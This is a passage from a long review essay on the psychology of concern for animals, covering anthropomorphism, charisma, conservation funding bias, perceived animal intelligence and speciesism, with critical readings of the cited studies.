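Writing about how animals are like humans raised concern for animals and lowered speciesism, while writing about how humans are like animals had no more effect than writing about telephones. The effect on concern for other people is less clear. Participants who likened animals to humans scored significantly higher than those who likened humans to animals, but not significantly higher than those who wrote about telephones, so likening animals to humans may not have increased concern for people.

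Even here, the direction of the comparison is hard to separate from its content, because someone explaining why animals are like humans will probably describe what animals can do. The participants were also meat-eating students who answered right after writing. Still, the study shows that a few minutes' thought can change how many animals people say they owe concern to.

Some reminders of similarity make people like animals less. Batt describes an experiment by Beatson and Halloran in which watching bonobos mate made people feel more negative about bonobos. *Attitudes toward animals* (2009) reports that when an online survey brought death to mind, reminders of humans' animal nature made even pet owners less positive about the average pet. One explanation is that people dislike remembering that they too are mortal bodies, and distance themselves from whatever reminds them of it.

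Describing animals in human terms seems to benefit them. Butterfield (2012), in *Mangy mutt or furry friend*, used scenarios about dogs and people, worded in either humanising or plain terms, and concluded that anthropomorphism promotes animal welfare. How humanlike animals seem to people is also linked to people's social integration, education and experience with animals, according to Discover Magazine's *You May Think Animals Are More Human-Like Because of Your Social Life*.

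### Is it all about prediction?

Ragusa's 2025 synthesis proposes one mechanism for most of these findings. It draws on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects itself when it is wrong. People have a rich model of how other humans look and move. A mammal fits this model fairly well, so the observer can infer the animal's state quickly and confidently. Because a beetle fits it badly, the prediction errors stay large and empathy stays weak.

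The article is a narrative review with no new data, and some of its claims are much better supported than others. Experiments show early attention to faces and living movement, and the dog study tested the link between gaze and oxytocin, but these are only parts of the account. The central claim is that an animal gets less empathy because it causes more prediction error, and Ragusa cites no study that measured both. He also says that computational models reproduce people's ratings of animals' sentience, but he cites none and later lists building such models as a future goal.

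Some of the citations also don't seem to support the claims they are attached to. For the claim that people's brains respond more strongly to suffering mammals than to suffering reptiles or insects, the citation appears to be to Cao and colleagues (2015), who studied racial bias in responses to other people's pain. The claim that growing up with reptiles or insects flattens the gradient appears to rest on three studies of infants' attention and arousal, none of which is about that. Dollion and colleagues did study French children living with animals, and found no detectable difference.

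A deeper problem is that people don't feel much for clams, which are extremely easy to predict because they hardly do anything. Humans should also fit the human model best, yet raters claimed to understand orangutans slightly better. Ragusa accounts for exceptions such as the octopus by giving extra weight to attributed intelligence. That may well be right, but it means ease of prediction isn't the whole explanation. His caveats include unmatched pictures, familiarity, danger and a shortage of non-Western participants, any of which could produce part of the gradient.

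### Surface and deep similarity

Most of the cues above are surface similarities, which a person can see or hear, such as eyes, legs or a cry. Deep similarity is a shared inner organisation, such as nerves that detect injury, a brain that produces fear, or hormones that support bonding. The two often coincide. Prato-Previde and colleagues point out that vertebrates share many of the basic biological mechanisms behind social life, so a person who sees something familiar in a dog is partly right about how it works inside.

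A doll has a human-like face but can't feel anything, and a fish may have much of the machinery for pain but no way of showing it that people recognise. If surface cues drive concern, people should care more about the doll than it deserves and less about the fish, and correct information should do little to change that.

The existing evidence points to both. In the survey by Miralles and colleagues, raters saw only photographs and their answers still showed a strong gradient, though what they already knew about the animals may have contributed. Bastian and colleagues changed how many animals people felt obliged to care about without changing any animal's appearance. In their first two studies, the increase came with a stronger belief that animals have sensations, as we would expect if people care about animals' minds. But in the first study, participants seem to have marked which animals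 they felt obliged to care about before they rated the cow's capacity for sensations, so they may have adjusted their beliefs to fit the concern they had just expressed.

An experiment could separate the effect of surface cues from that of beliefs about what an animal can feel by varying both. Some people would see a fish as it is, and others would see the same fish with larger, more mobile eyes, which Ragusa suggests virtual reality could provide. Half of each group would read that the species has nerves for detecting injury, and half that it lacks them. If the eyes raised concern even among people who had read that the fish couldn't feel injury, that would be good evidence that surface cues matter. Batt's existing data could give a first answer without a new experiment. Her index mixes traits that a drawing reveals, such as limbs and eyes, with traits it hides, such as body temperature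 control and mating system, and she reports only how the whole index relates to liking. Splitting the index would show whether the hidden traits predict liking after accounting for the visible ones.

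## Charisma: size, beauty, cuteness and fame

People love whales more than herring, though both lack most of the humanlike features that might make people care about an animal. A blue whale has no legs, no neck and a face that hardly moves. People also cross continents to see tigers, which look no more like people than badgers do.

Both animals have charisma, a term from conservation biology. According to *The twenty most charismatic species* (Albert, Luque and Courchamp, 2018), the word first appeared in this sense in a 1990 paper by the biologist Reed Noss, who listed charisma as a requirement for a flagship species. Campaigners use flagship species, like the giant panda on WWF's logo, to attract attention and money.

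### What charisma consists of

Nguyen, Malina and colleagues (2023), in *WASP*, define charisma as any property of a species that determines how people perceive and judge it. This definition is too broad to separate charisma from similarity to humans, because it includes looking like a human. The narrower list of size, beauty, cuteness and fame keeps the two separate. An animal doesn't need all four to be charismatic. Crocodiles, for example, are large and famous, but few people call them beautiful.

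Unlike size, beauty and cuteness, fame depends on what people have seen and heard, and only indirectly on the animal's body. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study of Australian birds by Garnett and colleagues, in which respondents favoured small, colourful, melodious birds when stating preferences between birds. When the same people had to name the most attractive birds themselves, they tended to name large birds that are common in Australian culture. The researchers attributed this to people knowing the large birds better, because Australians promote them more.

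Any measure based on internet searches or page views may mostly pick up fame, because people look up animals such as chickens for many reasons besides finding them charming. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* (Ladle, Alves-Martins and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study of Wikipedia page views in which farmed birds and birds in the pet trade were particularly prominent.

### The most charismatic animals

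Albert and colleagues wanted to list charismatic species without choosing the candidates themselves. In an online survey in 2011, 4,522 people each named the ten wild animals they found most charismatic. Another 224 children, aged about ten, did the same on paper at schools in London, Córdoba and Limours, near Paris. The researchers also recorded which wild animals appeared on the homepages of zoos in the world's 100 largest cities and on the posters of Disney and Pixar films, assuming that zoos and studios pick animals that attract the public. They combined the four rankings with equal weight.

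The tiger came first, followed by the lion, elephant, giraffe, leopard, panda, cheetah, polar bear, wolf and gorilla. The next ten were the chimpanzee, zebra, hippopotamus, great white shark, crocodile, dolphin, rhinoceros, brown bear, koala and blue whale. Eighteen of the twenty are mammals, and all except the koala are large.

The list differs a lot from a ranking by kinship or resemblance. The chimpanzee, our closest living relative along with the bonobo, comes eleventh, behind the giraffe. Raters in the survey by Miralles and colleagues most often claimed to understand the orangutan's feelings, but the orangutan isn't in the top twenty. Mammals dominate the list, so kinship may help an animal get onto it, but it doesn't explain the order near the top.

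Survey respondents also linked each animal they named to one or more of six traits: rare, endangered, beautiful, cute, impressive and dangerous. They called the koala cute but not impressive and the crocodile dangerous but not beautiful, and nobody called the great white shark cute. Albert and colleagues conclude that a species can be charismatic because it is endearing or terrifying.

The survey asked only which animals people found charismatic, a word the teachers explained to the children as "attractive, appealing, and preferred". Charisma in this sense is a poor guide to how much people care about an animal. Someone who names the crocodile may be fascinated by it without minding much what happens to it.

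The sample was also narrow. About 87% of the online respondents answered in French and 70% were women, although Albert and colleagues found no clear link between language or sex and the choice of species. Conservation campaigns may have created some of the charisma the survey measured, particularly for the panda and the polar bear.

Birds may be missing from the list partly because of how the researchers counted votes. They kept "elephant" as one animal, although it covers more than one species, but they split answers such as "eagle", "shark" and "bear" between species, using a second survey that asked people which one they had meant. "Eagle" had 1,192 votes in the online survey, of which 468 went to the golden eagle and 315 to the bald eagle. Votes that named the golden eagle outright brought its total to 613. Counted as one animal, as elephants were, eagles would have had at least 1,355.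 Sharks and bears made the list even though their votes were split, so it is hard to say whether eagles would have made it if they had been counted together.

*The paradoxical extinction of the most charismatic animals* bases its top ten on the same four sources, so its agreement with this list is not independent confirmation.

Nguyen and colleagues designed a much broader survey, the World Archives of Species Perception. Its animal half covers 1,980 species in ten groups, from mammals to corals, and asks people to rate each one for cuteness, danger, beauty, intelligence, endangered status and importance to its ecosystem. The researchers sampled species randomly within each group, favouring variety, and matched each to a photograph from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. Their 2023 paper describes the survey's design but doesn't report results. Unlike a list of favourites,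 a survey like this could show whether being seen as beautiful helps a beetle as much as it helps a leopard.

### How much size explains

Body size seems to be the best single predictor of charisma among vertebrates. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Berti and colleagues combined nine published studies of the popularity of more than 13,000 vertebrates and concluded that size is a good proxy for charisma.

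Across all vertebrates, however, size is correlated with kinship to humans. Most frogs and fish are small and distantly related to us, while many mammals are large and closely related. A better way to test the effect of size is to compare animals within one group, all equally related to humans.

Johnson, Kansky and colleagues (2010), in *Size, Rarity and Charisma*, studied the prices that hunters pay to shoot African animals. Within both the cat family and the bovids (antelopes, buffalo and their relatives), larger species cost more. The relationship followed a power law,

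price ∝ size^*k*

where *k* was about 1.0 for cats and about 0.4 for bovids. A cat species twice as large as another therefore costs about twice as much to shoot, while a bovid twice as large costs only about a third more. Much of the variation in price remained after the researchers accounted for size and rarity, and they suggest that charisma may explain some of it.

Trophy prices show that buyers value a lion highly, but not that they care about its welfare, since they are paying to kill it. Ladle and colleagues describe how this kind of attraction can drive a species towards extinction. Collectors prize rare animals, so the price of a species rises as it becomes rarer, which gives people more reason to hunt the ones that are left.

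Rays and skates offer another comparison among animals equally related to humans, and none of them looks much like a human. In *Too threatened to try*, Temple, Rosinski and colleagues (2026) matched 7,124 publications to 651 species, from a 15-centimetre sleeper ray to a manta ray with a seven-metre wingspan. Large species and those with distinctive shapes attracted more research. But the researchers classed size, shape, pattern and colour as charisma traits without having anyone rate the rays for appeal, and scientists might study large rays for other reasons, such as their value to fisheries. The estimate for size also includes any indirect effects, for example if larger rays live at depths that are easier to reach.

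Large size isn't enough to make people like an animal. When students rated drawings of animals in Batt's study, they liked the sparrow more than the eagle or the emu. A line drawing can make a sparrow look as big as an emu, so size may matter less when people can't see it. The preference for small songbirds in the Australian study suggests that colour and song can also make up for small size.

### Cuteness

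The koala is the exception to the size rule on the list of twenty, and the obvious reason is that it is cute. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that people respond to a set of infant features he called the baby schema. These features include a head that is large for the body, a round face, a high forehead, big eyes, and a small nose and mouth. A koala keeps several of them for life.

The best evidence that these features matter comes from experiments that alter only those features of a face. In *Baby schema in infant faces induces cuteness perception and motivation for caretaking in adults*, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009) edited photographs of babies to strengthen or weaken the schema. Students rated the babies with rounder faces and larger eyes as cuter, and said they felt more motivated to care for them. In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception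 and gaze allocation in children*, Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014) made similar changes to the faces of people, dogs and cats. Young children found the more babyish versions cuter in animals as well as people.

Cuteness may also affect how people behave. In *Viewing cute images increases behavioral carefulness* (2009), Sherman, Haidt and Coan found that people who had just looked at puppies and kittens did better at a game requiring a steady hand with tweezers than people who had looked at adult dogs and cats. They interpreted this as preparation for handling something small and fragile. However, the result doesn't show that people would give up money or meat for a cute animal.

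The baby schema is partly a form of similarity to humans, since its features are those of a human infant. But an animal can have these features without looking much like a human overall. A seal pup is cuter than an adult chimpanzee, though the chimpanzee looks far more like an adult human. The schema also requires a face, so it can do little to make people care about animals without one, such as mussels.

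Because the survey by Miralles and colleagues left out young animals, it says little about the animals people find cutest.

### Whether charisma or danger of extinction attracts support

Colléony and colleagues (2016) found that an animal's charisma influenced people's conservation preferences more than its endangered status did. If people wanted to prevent extinctions, they would instead give most to the species closest to disappearing. Albert and colleagues point out that participants in the study chose from a fixed set of animals, so the result depends partly on which animals were included.

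Charisma and endangered status are hard to separate. In *Factors Influencing the Sponsoring of Animals in Slovak Zoos*, threatened species had a median appeal score of 2.23, compared with 0.6 for other species. Heavier species were also more appealing, with a correlation of 0.42. Knowing that an animal is endangered may make it more appealing. In the survey by Albert and colleagues, the three traits people chose most often for the top twenty species were "beautiful", "impressive" and "endangered". Yet people consistently described only half of these species as endangered, while the researchers say all of them are.

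The evidence on donations is mixed. *A scoping review into the impact of animal imagery on pro-environmental outcomes* reports that in online experiments, an appealing species such as a polar bear raised more money than an unappealing one such as a stonefly. But Veríssimo and colleagues analysed a large offline fundraising campaign and found that neither the appeal of a species nor its familiarity affected donations. The Slovak zoo study also found no significant link between how much sponsors gave for a species and its appeal, size or closeness to humans.

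The review suggests that differences in method may explain the conflict. Alternatively, charisma may mainly affect whether people notice an appeal, and have less effect on how much they give once they have decided to help. Sponsorship figures could then miss most of its influence, because they only cover people who have already decided to give. Either way, these two null results with real donors are a reason not to assume that people will give more money to help an animal just because they like it more.

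### Public spending

Governments spend far more on some animals than individual donors do, and their spending is more clearly imbalanced. The European Union's LIFE programme has paid for conservation projects since 1992. Mammola, Riccardi and colleagues (*Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030*, 2020) examined 835 of its projects up to 2018 that focused on animal species, and found that it invested 468 times more per species in vertebrates than in invertebrates.

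This figure divides the money by all known European species, including the great majority that received nothing. Dividing by the species that did receive money gives a very different result:

| | Vertebrates | Invertebrates |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | €970 million | €150 million |
| Known species in Europe | about 1,800 | about 130,300 |
| Species funded | 410 | 78 |
| Share of known species funded | 23% | 0.06% |
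| Spending per known species | about €539,000 | about €1,150 |
| Spending per funded species | about €2.4 million | about €1.9 million |

The bias is almost entirely in which species get funded at all. A vertebrate was about 380 times as likely to be funded as an invertebrate, but among funded species, vertebrates received only about 1.2 times as much. Multiplying the two ratios gives the overall ratio of 468. The freshwater pearl mussel, which has no face, was the target of a few very expensive projects.

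The figure of 468 probably also exaggerates the neglect of invertebrates. Mammola and colleagues left out projects aimed at whole ecosystems, and restoring a meadow may help hundreds of insect species without projects of their own. Equal spending per species would not be a sensible goal either, since many of the 130,300 invertebrate species presumably need no help. But it would be surprising if 23% of vertebrate species needed help and only 0.06% of invertebrate species did.

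Mammola and colleagues then tested whether a species' extinction risk, body size or online popularity, measured by Google searches from 2010 to 2019, predicted how many projects it had. Only popularity was a significant predictor. Most projects focused on species that were not threatened.

They infer that charisma drives European conservation, but their analysis can't fully support this. Many of the projects began long before 2010, so the projects may have prompted some of the searches, for instance when a reintroduced lynx made the news. Popularity also correlated strongly with body size, so some of the effect attributed to popularity may have been due to size. And because the data covered only species that already had projects, the test can't explain why more than 130,000 invertebrates had none.

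Charisma also seems to affect spending on plants, where kinship and humanlike faces can't be the reason. Ladle and colleagues cite a study in which plants with attractive flowers received more conservation funding regardless of their extinction risk.

Research beyond Europe suggests the same pattern. In *Taxonomic Bias Persists in Ecology and Evolution Research Despite Decades of Concern*, Pollo and Kasumovic (2026) write that vertebrates, especially birds and mammals, attract most conservation effort. Their evidence includes a 2025 analysis of global conservation funding by Guénard and colleagues. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* found that efforts to help threatened species are uneven across groups, and notably insufficient or absent for 58% of threatened land species. Its researchers couldn't tell how many of these species people had neglected and how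 many had received help that wasn't recorded in the databases.

Australia's wildfires of 2019 and 2020 burnt 17% of the koala's range, and Australian governments committed at least $12 million to its recovery. The same fires burnt the entire known range of 382 invertebrate species. *This is the way the world ends* (Woinarski, Braby and colleagues, 2024) reports that the koala received far more money than all 382 together.

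Saving a charismatic animal can even drive an uncharismatic one extinct. The California condor, a huge vulture, was down to fewer than 30 wild birds by 1982. *Conservation of parasites* (Lymbery and Smit, 2023) estimates that its rescue cost about $115 million over 35 years. A species of louse that lived only on the condor is now extinct, and researchers believe that staff deliberately killed the last ones when they set up the condors' captive breeding colony.

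### Other reasons to favour large animals

People might spend more on large vertebrates for reasons other than charm, such as knowing more about them. Woinarski and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists have described only about 30% of Australia's invertebrates, and nobody can write a recovery plan for an undiscovered species. They estimate that about 9,100 Australian land and freshwater invertebrate species have died out since 1788, with plausible bounds from 1,465 to 56,828, but Australian law lists only one as extinct.

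But ignorance can't fully explain the koala's advantage, because scientists knew the 382 burnt-out species well enough to map their ranges, although they may not have known how to help them. The preference also causes some of this ignorance, since little interest in invertebrates leads to few surveys, and without surveys it is hard to show that a species needs protection.

Large animals might also do more for their ecosystems. Many need a lot of space, so protecting a tiger's forest also protects whatever else lives there. Biologists call such an animal an umbrella species. Some ecologists have also argued that losing one invertebrate usually matters less, because other species can do the same job. These are fair reasons for some of the spending. But Mammola and colleagues note that protecting umbrella species has had mixed results, and in several cases did little for other species. A forest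 reserve also doesn't help a snail that lives only on a hillside elsewhere.

Extinction risk would be another good reason to favor large animals, since they often breed slowly and recover badly from hunting. But in the LIFE data, risk didn't predict the number of projects. Temple and colleagues found that endangered and critically endangered rays received less research than rays at lower risk. They suggest that scientists prefer species threatened enough to justify a study but still common enough to find.

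The last alternative is convenience, since elephants may be easier to count than beetles. Most of the evidence on this comes from scientists, whose choice of which animals to study partly determines what everyone else knows.

### Whether scientists share the preference

Pollo and Kasumovic used an algorithm to identify the animals in about 1.4 million papers on ecology and evolution. Vertebrates appeared in 53.9% of the papers that mentioned animals, although they make up only 4.7% of known animal species. In journals that accept work on any animal, the share of papers on vertebrates has stayed about the same since 2001, when biologists were starting to publish complaints about the bias. Papers on vertebrates received about 10% more citations and 43% more mentions online than papers on invertebrates in the same journal.

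Charisma fits only part of this pattern. Mammals and fish were the most overrepresented animals relative to their number of species, but people generally feel little for fish. Fisheries are probably the reason for much of the research on fish. Insects were among the most studied groups in absolute terms, and were underrepresented only because there are so many insect species.

Pollo and Kasumovic also surveyed 868 people who had studied animal behaviour to find out why scientists choose the animals they do (*Drivers of Taxonomic Bias in Ecology and Evolution*, 2026). About 43% had worked with birds and the same share with mammals, compared with 6% for molluscs.

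Convenience did not explain the difference between these groups. Scientists rarely rated birds and mammals as easier to find, observe, keep or buy than other animals, and they rated molluscs as easy to work with in both the field and the laboratory. Convenience mattered more for choices within a group, where the most popular genera tended to be easier to work with. However, scientists rated only the species they had most recently studied, so someone who had given up on snails because they were too difficult would not have rated them.

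Scientists' affection for animals matched the pattern better. They felt more positively about vertebrates than about most other animals, and those who were fonder of a group were more likely to have worked with it. Even those who had never studied birds or mammals mostly liked them. Bird researchers were also more likely than invertebrate researchers to have had a related hobby, in their case birdwatching, before they studied their species.

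But affection can also result from the work. Most participants said that their interest in a group had grown after studying it. Many had studied an animal because a supervisor suggested it, which was common until they had a permanent job. Supervisors' preferences may therefore determine which animals their students study.

The survey also found that scientists who studied birds and mammals were no more likely than others to say that the type of animal drove their research, as opposed to the topic or their career prospects. They should have been more likely to say so if love of the animals drew them to the work. The survey reached mostly people on a mailing list built from journal articles, and only about 5% of those contacted completed it, so scientists with strong feelings about the subject may be overrepresented.

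The survey makes it unlikely that convenience is the main reason scientists neglect most invertebrates, and it moderately supports the idea that scientists share the public's preferences. The questionnaire recorded only how positively they felt about animals, so it can't show how much of that feeling is a response to charisma itself. A zoologist may like primates because they are beautiful, look human or seem clever.

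## Perceived mind: intelligence, feeling and species membership

The last of the four explanations for why people care more about some animals than others is that some animals seem cleverer. It sounds the most like a good reason, because many people would say that an animal deserves more concern if it can think or suffer, while few would say so of an animal with a round face.

Besides the octopus, Ragusa mentions parrots as animals people care about because they seem intelligent. But parrots are also colourful and can talk, so such examples can't separate intelligence from other traits. Experiments can isolate its effect by changing only what people believe about an animal's mind.

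### Thinking and feeling

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) distinguishes two aspects of mind. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, hunger and joy, and agency is the capacity to think, plan and control oneself. People connect experience with the right not to be harmed and agency with responsibility. They credit a baby with a lot of experience and very little agency, so they think it deserves protection but not blame.

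If so, concern for animals should depend mostly on experience, and a cow that can suffer should matter whether or not it can solve puzzles. But people rarely judge an animal's experience separately from its intelligence. *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less* (Piazza and Loughnan, 2016) describes earlier work in which an animal's perceived intelligence and its perceived capacity to suffer or feel pleasure were highly correlated. Together they formed one of two influences on the animal's moral standing, and the other was how dangerous it seemed.

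To test whether intelligence matters apart from feeling, Caviola and colleagues' *Becoming speciesist* varied intelligence and held feeling fixed. It used a story about magical snow that had made some people and monkeys very smart and others much less so. The smart ones could speak, solve hard puzzles and plan for the future, but all could feel pain and emotions equally. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save, each with one passenger.

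The 64 American and 91 Spanish adults tended to save the smarter of the two monkeys and the smarter of the two people. Agency therefore affects whom people save even when they have read that experience is equal. The 94 Spanish children showed the same tendency, but the 58 American children had no significant preference.

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked 207 American children and 222 adults how smart humans, dogs and pigs are, and how much each can feel pain, sadness and fear. People who saw a larger gap in intelligence between humans and an animal favoured humans more when deciding whose life to save. The perceived gap in capacity to feel did not significantly predict their choices.

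Feeling may still matter. The scale had only four points, and if almost everyone thinks that dogs and pigs feel a lot of pain, the answers vary too little to predict anything. The link also came close to statistical significance among adults.

The results may also depend on what people are asked, because deciding whose life to save is different from deciding whether an animal's suffering counts. In the 2011 experiments by Bastian and colleagues, greater concern was associated with a stronger belief that animals have sensations. Perhaps people consider agency when they rank lives and experience when they decide whom to protect from harm. Asking people both questions about the same animals would test this.

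### Does intelligence cause concern?

People might care about an animal because they think it is clever, or they might overestimate its intelligence because they already care about it. Piazza and Loughnan tested the first possibility with an invented animal, so that nobody could already have feelings about it. They asked 59 Americans to imagine that scientists had discovered a species called trablans on another planet. Half read that trablans were inquisitive, used tools and could memorise sequences to get food. The other half read that they had none of these traits.

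One of the scientists then proposed hunting and eating the trablans, although the expedition had enough food. When the trablans were intelligent, 93.5% of participants voted against the hunt, compared with 60.7% when they were not. Average moral standing, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.2 for the intelligent trablans and 3.7 for the others. Participants' diets were only weakly related to their answers. Intelligence had the same effect in a follow-up experiment, whether the scientists had food to spare or were close to running out.

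So intelligence can make people care more about an animal. But the description didn't mention pain, and some participants may have assumed that a clever animal also feels more. Most participants also voted to spare the unintelligent trablans, so people can object to killing an animal even if it doesn't seem clever.

How people use animals also affects how much mind they see in them, most clearly with meat. Most people care about animals and also eat them, which psychologists call the "meat paradox". Observatory's *The Paradox of How We Relate to the Intelligence and Emotions* summarises a 2014 review in which Loughnan, Bastian and Haslam argued that when people's ideals conflict with what they like doing, they tend to give up the ideals first. One way to do this is to decide that the animal has less of a mind.

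Piazza and Loughnan report that *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) and related work found that people lower their estimates of an animal's intelligence when reminded that eating it conflicts with its moral standing. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) describes denial of the capacity to suffer as a key reason why people give food animals a lower moral status. It also cites evidence that people deny this capacity more to food animals than to pets.

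Learning that somebody eats an animal can be enough to make people consider it less capable of suffering. Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of "Food Animals"* describes an experiment by Boyka Bratanova's team, in which Americans read about tree kangaroos in Papua New Guinea. Those who read that people there eat the kangaroos considered them less capable of suffering and less deserving of concern than those who read only that the kangaroos live there. The effect appeared even when the local people had only collected kangaroos that a storm had knocked out of the trees.

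The usual explanation is that denying an animal's mind relieves discomfort about eating it. This explains the tree kangaroo case less well, because the Americans weren't eating them. Some may have been defending meat-eating in general. Others may have reasoned that people wouldn't eat an animal that suffers much, which would be a bad inference but not a self-serving one.

### Accepting that pigs are clever

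People can also accept that an animal is intelligent without caring more about it. Piazza and Loughnan suspected that this happens with pigs. They gave 143 British pork eaters a text about pigs, tapirs or trablans, a fictional animal from a distant planet. Some versions said the animal compared well with dogs in intelligence, and others said it was inferior to them. Participants then read that people in the West eat pigs, people in Asia and South America eat tapirs, and settlers on the distant planet eat trablans. They also read identical accounts of how badly farmers treat each animal. Their answers to five questions, such as how guilty they would feel about eating the animal and how wrong it would be, gave a moral standing score from 0 to 100.

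| | Less intelligent than dogs | Intelligent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 43.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 |
| Tapirs | 62.2 | 78.3 | 16.1 |
| Trablans | 54.4 | 77.2 | 22.8 |

Participants believed the descriptions they read, rating the pigs described as intelligent 5.6 out of 7 for intelligence, about the same as the tapirs and trablans described that way. But intelligence significantly raised the moral standing only of tapirs and trablans, not of pigs. Piazza and Loughnan concluded that people disregard the intelligence of animals they eat.

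The experiment doesn't quite establish this. The effect was significant for tapirs and not for pigs, but the two effects could still be similar in size, and a direct test found no significant difference between the three effects (*p* = .319). The text also changed beliefs about pigs somewhat less, because participants who read that pigs were unintelligent didn't fully believe it. They still rated pigs' intelligence at 2.8 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for trablans.

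Familiarity is another possible explanation. British people have heard about pigs all their lives but may know little about tapirs beyond a few paragraphs they have read. The experiment would have needed a familiar animal that Britons don't eat, such as the horse, to separate familiarity from self-interest.

In their next experiment, Piazza and Loughnan avoided this problem by asking everyone about pigs. Of the 117 British participants, some answered for themselves and others predicted the answers of John, a dog owner whose favourite food is bacon and who comes across information about pigs' intelligence while working on a project. Those answering for themselves averaged 33.5 if they read that dogs were smarter than pigs and 42.9 if they read the reverse, which was not a significant difference. The averages predicted for John were 29.3 and 59.6. This time the difference between the two effects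 was significant, and it appeared again when the researchers combined data from two earlier studies.

People evidently think a pig's intelligence ought to trouble a man who eats bacon, but it troubles them much less than they expect it to trouble him. Self-interest is a reasonable explanation. Another is that readers of a story about a man learning something about his favourite food tend to imagine that it changes him.

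Both experiments found that intelligence raised participants' own concern for pigs by about nine points. The precision-weighted average of the two estimates is also nine points, with a margin of error of about nine. This is weak evidence of a small effect, which fits the data better than no effect.

Some meat eaters may prefer not to learn how intelligent the animals they eat are. In an unpublished study of 120 people that Piazza and Loughnan mention, those more committed to eating meat were less interested in reading scientific articles about pigs' cognitive abilities (a correlation of −.28). Commitment to eating meat was almost unrelated to interest in articles about dogs.

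### Humans and equally intelligent animals

If people favour humans only because humans are more intelligent, the preference should disappear when an animal is equally intelligent. If it remains, some of it may be speciesism, which means giving beings with the same capacities different moral weight because of their species. *The moral standing of animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) found that people value members of some species less even after accounting for beliefs about intelligence and sentience. Its measure of speciesism also predicted food choices and how much money and time people gave to help animals.

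Statistical adjustments can miss beliefs that a questionnaire measures badly. In *Humans first*, Caviola and colleagues instead used dilemmas in which a human and a chimpanzee both have a lethal disease and there is medicine for only one. They specified the mental capacities of both. In the first experiment, the 250 American participants included in the analysis read about cognitively impaired humans and chimpanzees at two levels of mental capacity. Those at the higher level had some language, basic plans and a sense of right and wrong, while those at the lower level acted mostly on impulse. A second experiment, with 253 people, extended the range to ordinary human intelligence and beyond, on the premise that technology could enhance some humans and chimpanzees.

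| | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human more capable | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Both at the higher level | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Both at the lower level | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Chimpanzee more capable | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Chimpanzee more capable (second experiment) | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Most people favoured the human when the two were equally capable, and two thirds did so even when the chimpanzee was more capable. But in the second experiment, where the chimpanzee could be as intelligent as an ordinary human or more so, only a slight majority favoured the less capable human, and that share was not significantly above half.

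Intelligence matters, but less than species. The answer scale ran from 1 (definitely save the human) to 7 (definitely save the chimpanzee). Averaged across the dilemmas in the first experiment, being human was worth about 1.9 points and being more capable about 0.5. In the second experiment, which included larger differences in capacity, the figures were about 1.4 and 0.6. These figures depend on which capacities the researchers chose, and a large enough difference in capacity might matter as much as species.

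The snowfall story gives a similar result with monkeys. Adults in both countries clearly favoured a person over an equally smart monkey. They leaned only slightly towards the person when the monkey was smart and the person was not, or when the person was smart but the monkey was smarter than any human. The evidence that adults favour humans over equally intelligent animals is therefore strong, but the evidence that they favour humans over more intelligent animals is weaker, particularly when the animal is very intelligent.

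Participants in the first chimpanzee experiment also gave mental capacity more weight when choosing between two chimpanzees than between two humans. About 48% would save the more capable chimpanzee, but only 32% would save the more capable human, and nearly everyone else said the choices were equally right. Caviola and colleagues suggest that this difference is speciesist, because it makes moral standing depend on intelligence for animals but not for humans. There was no clear difference of this kind in the monkey experiments, so the pattern may not be general.

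### Children in the sinking-boat dilemmas

Adults might favour humans because of something they learned or because the preference is innate. Wilks and colleagues investigated this by giving sinking-boat dilemmas to American adults and to children aged 5 to 9. One boat held humans and the other held dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to 100, and participants could also say they couldn't decide. An overall score ran from about −15 (always save the animals) through 0 (no preference) to 15 (always save the humans).

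| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Save one human over one dog | 35% | 85% |
| Save one dog over one human | 28% | 8% |
| Save one human over one pig | 57% | 93% |
| Save one pig over one human | 18% | 3% |
| Average preference for humans over dogs | 0.2 | 9.9 |
| Average preference for humans over pigs | 4.6 | 12.3 |

When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 71% of the children chose to save the dogs and 61% of the adults chose to save the human. The paper's abstract reports that "almost all" adults chose the human, which overstates the result for dogs.

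The children might have been saying which animals they liked, not what they thought was right, so Wilks and colleagues asked another 61 children and 64 adults what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The children's average preference was 1.7 for humans over dogs and 5.2 for humans over pigs, far below the adults' 10.7 and 12.0. The children were not just picking the bigger number, because the pattern remained after the researchers excluded those who would save ten plates over one human.

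Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent and sentient humans, dogs and pigs are, so different views of animals' minds can't explain why their choices differed so much. The snowfall story tested whether children and adults instead weighed intelligence differently. Faced with a person and an equally smart monkey, American and Spanish children favoured the person much less than adults did. Caviola and colleagues conclude that children put less weight on species itself.

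Children may also guess more, as in the kinship survey, or be more inclined to treat any two options equally. Neither can fully explain the result, because children in both countries tended to save a monkey smarter than any human rather than a smart person.

Wilks and colleagues suggest that adults' strong preference for humans is partly an ideology that people absorb in adolescence, as they learn how society uses animals. Consistent with this, preference for humans didn't increase with age between 5 and 9. The Vegan Society's *Is speciesism inevitable?* gives a researcher's account of a study in which children aged 6 to 11 ranked 19 animals, including a human, in the order they should get medicine. The results supported the idea that children are less inclined than adults to value animals for what they offer people.

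This does not yet show that children learn to favour humans. Nobody followed the same children into adulthood, and adults differ from children in many ways besides exposure to social norms. For instance, adults may be more aware of how a death affects a family. The children were also mostly white, urban Americans. Wilks and colleagues suggest testing children who grow up seeing people farm or hunt animals, who might come to favour humans sooner.

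### Other reasons to save the human

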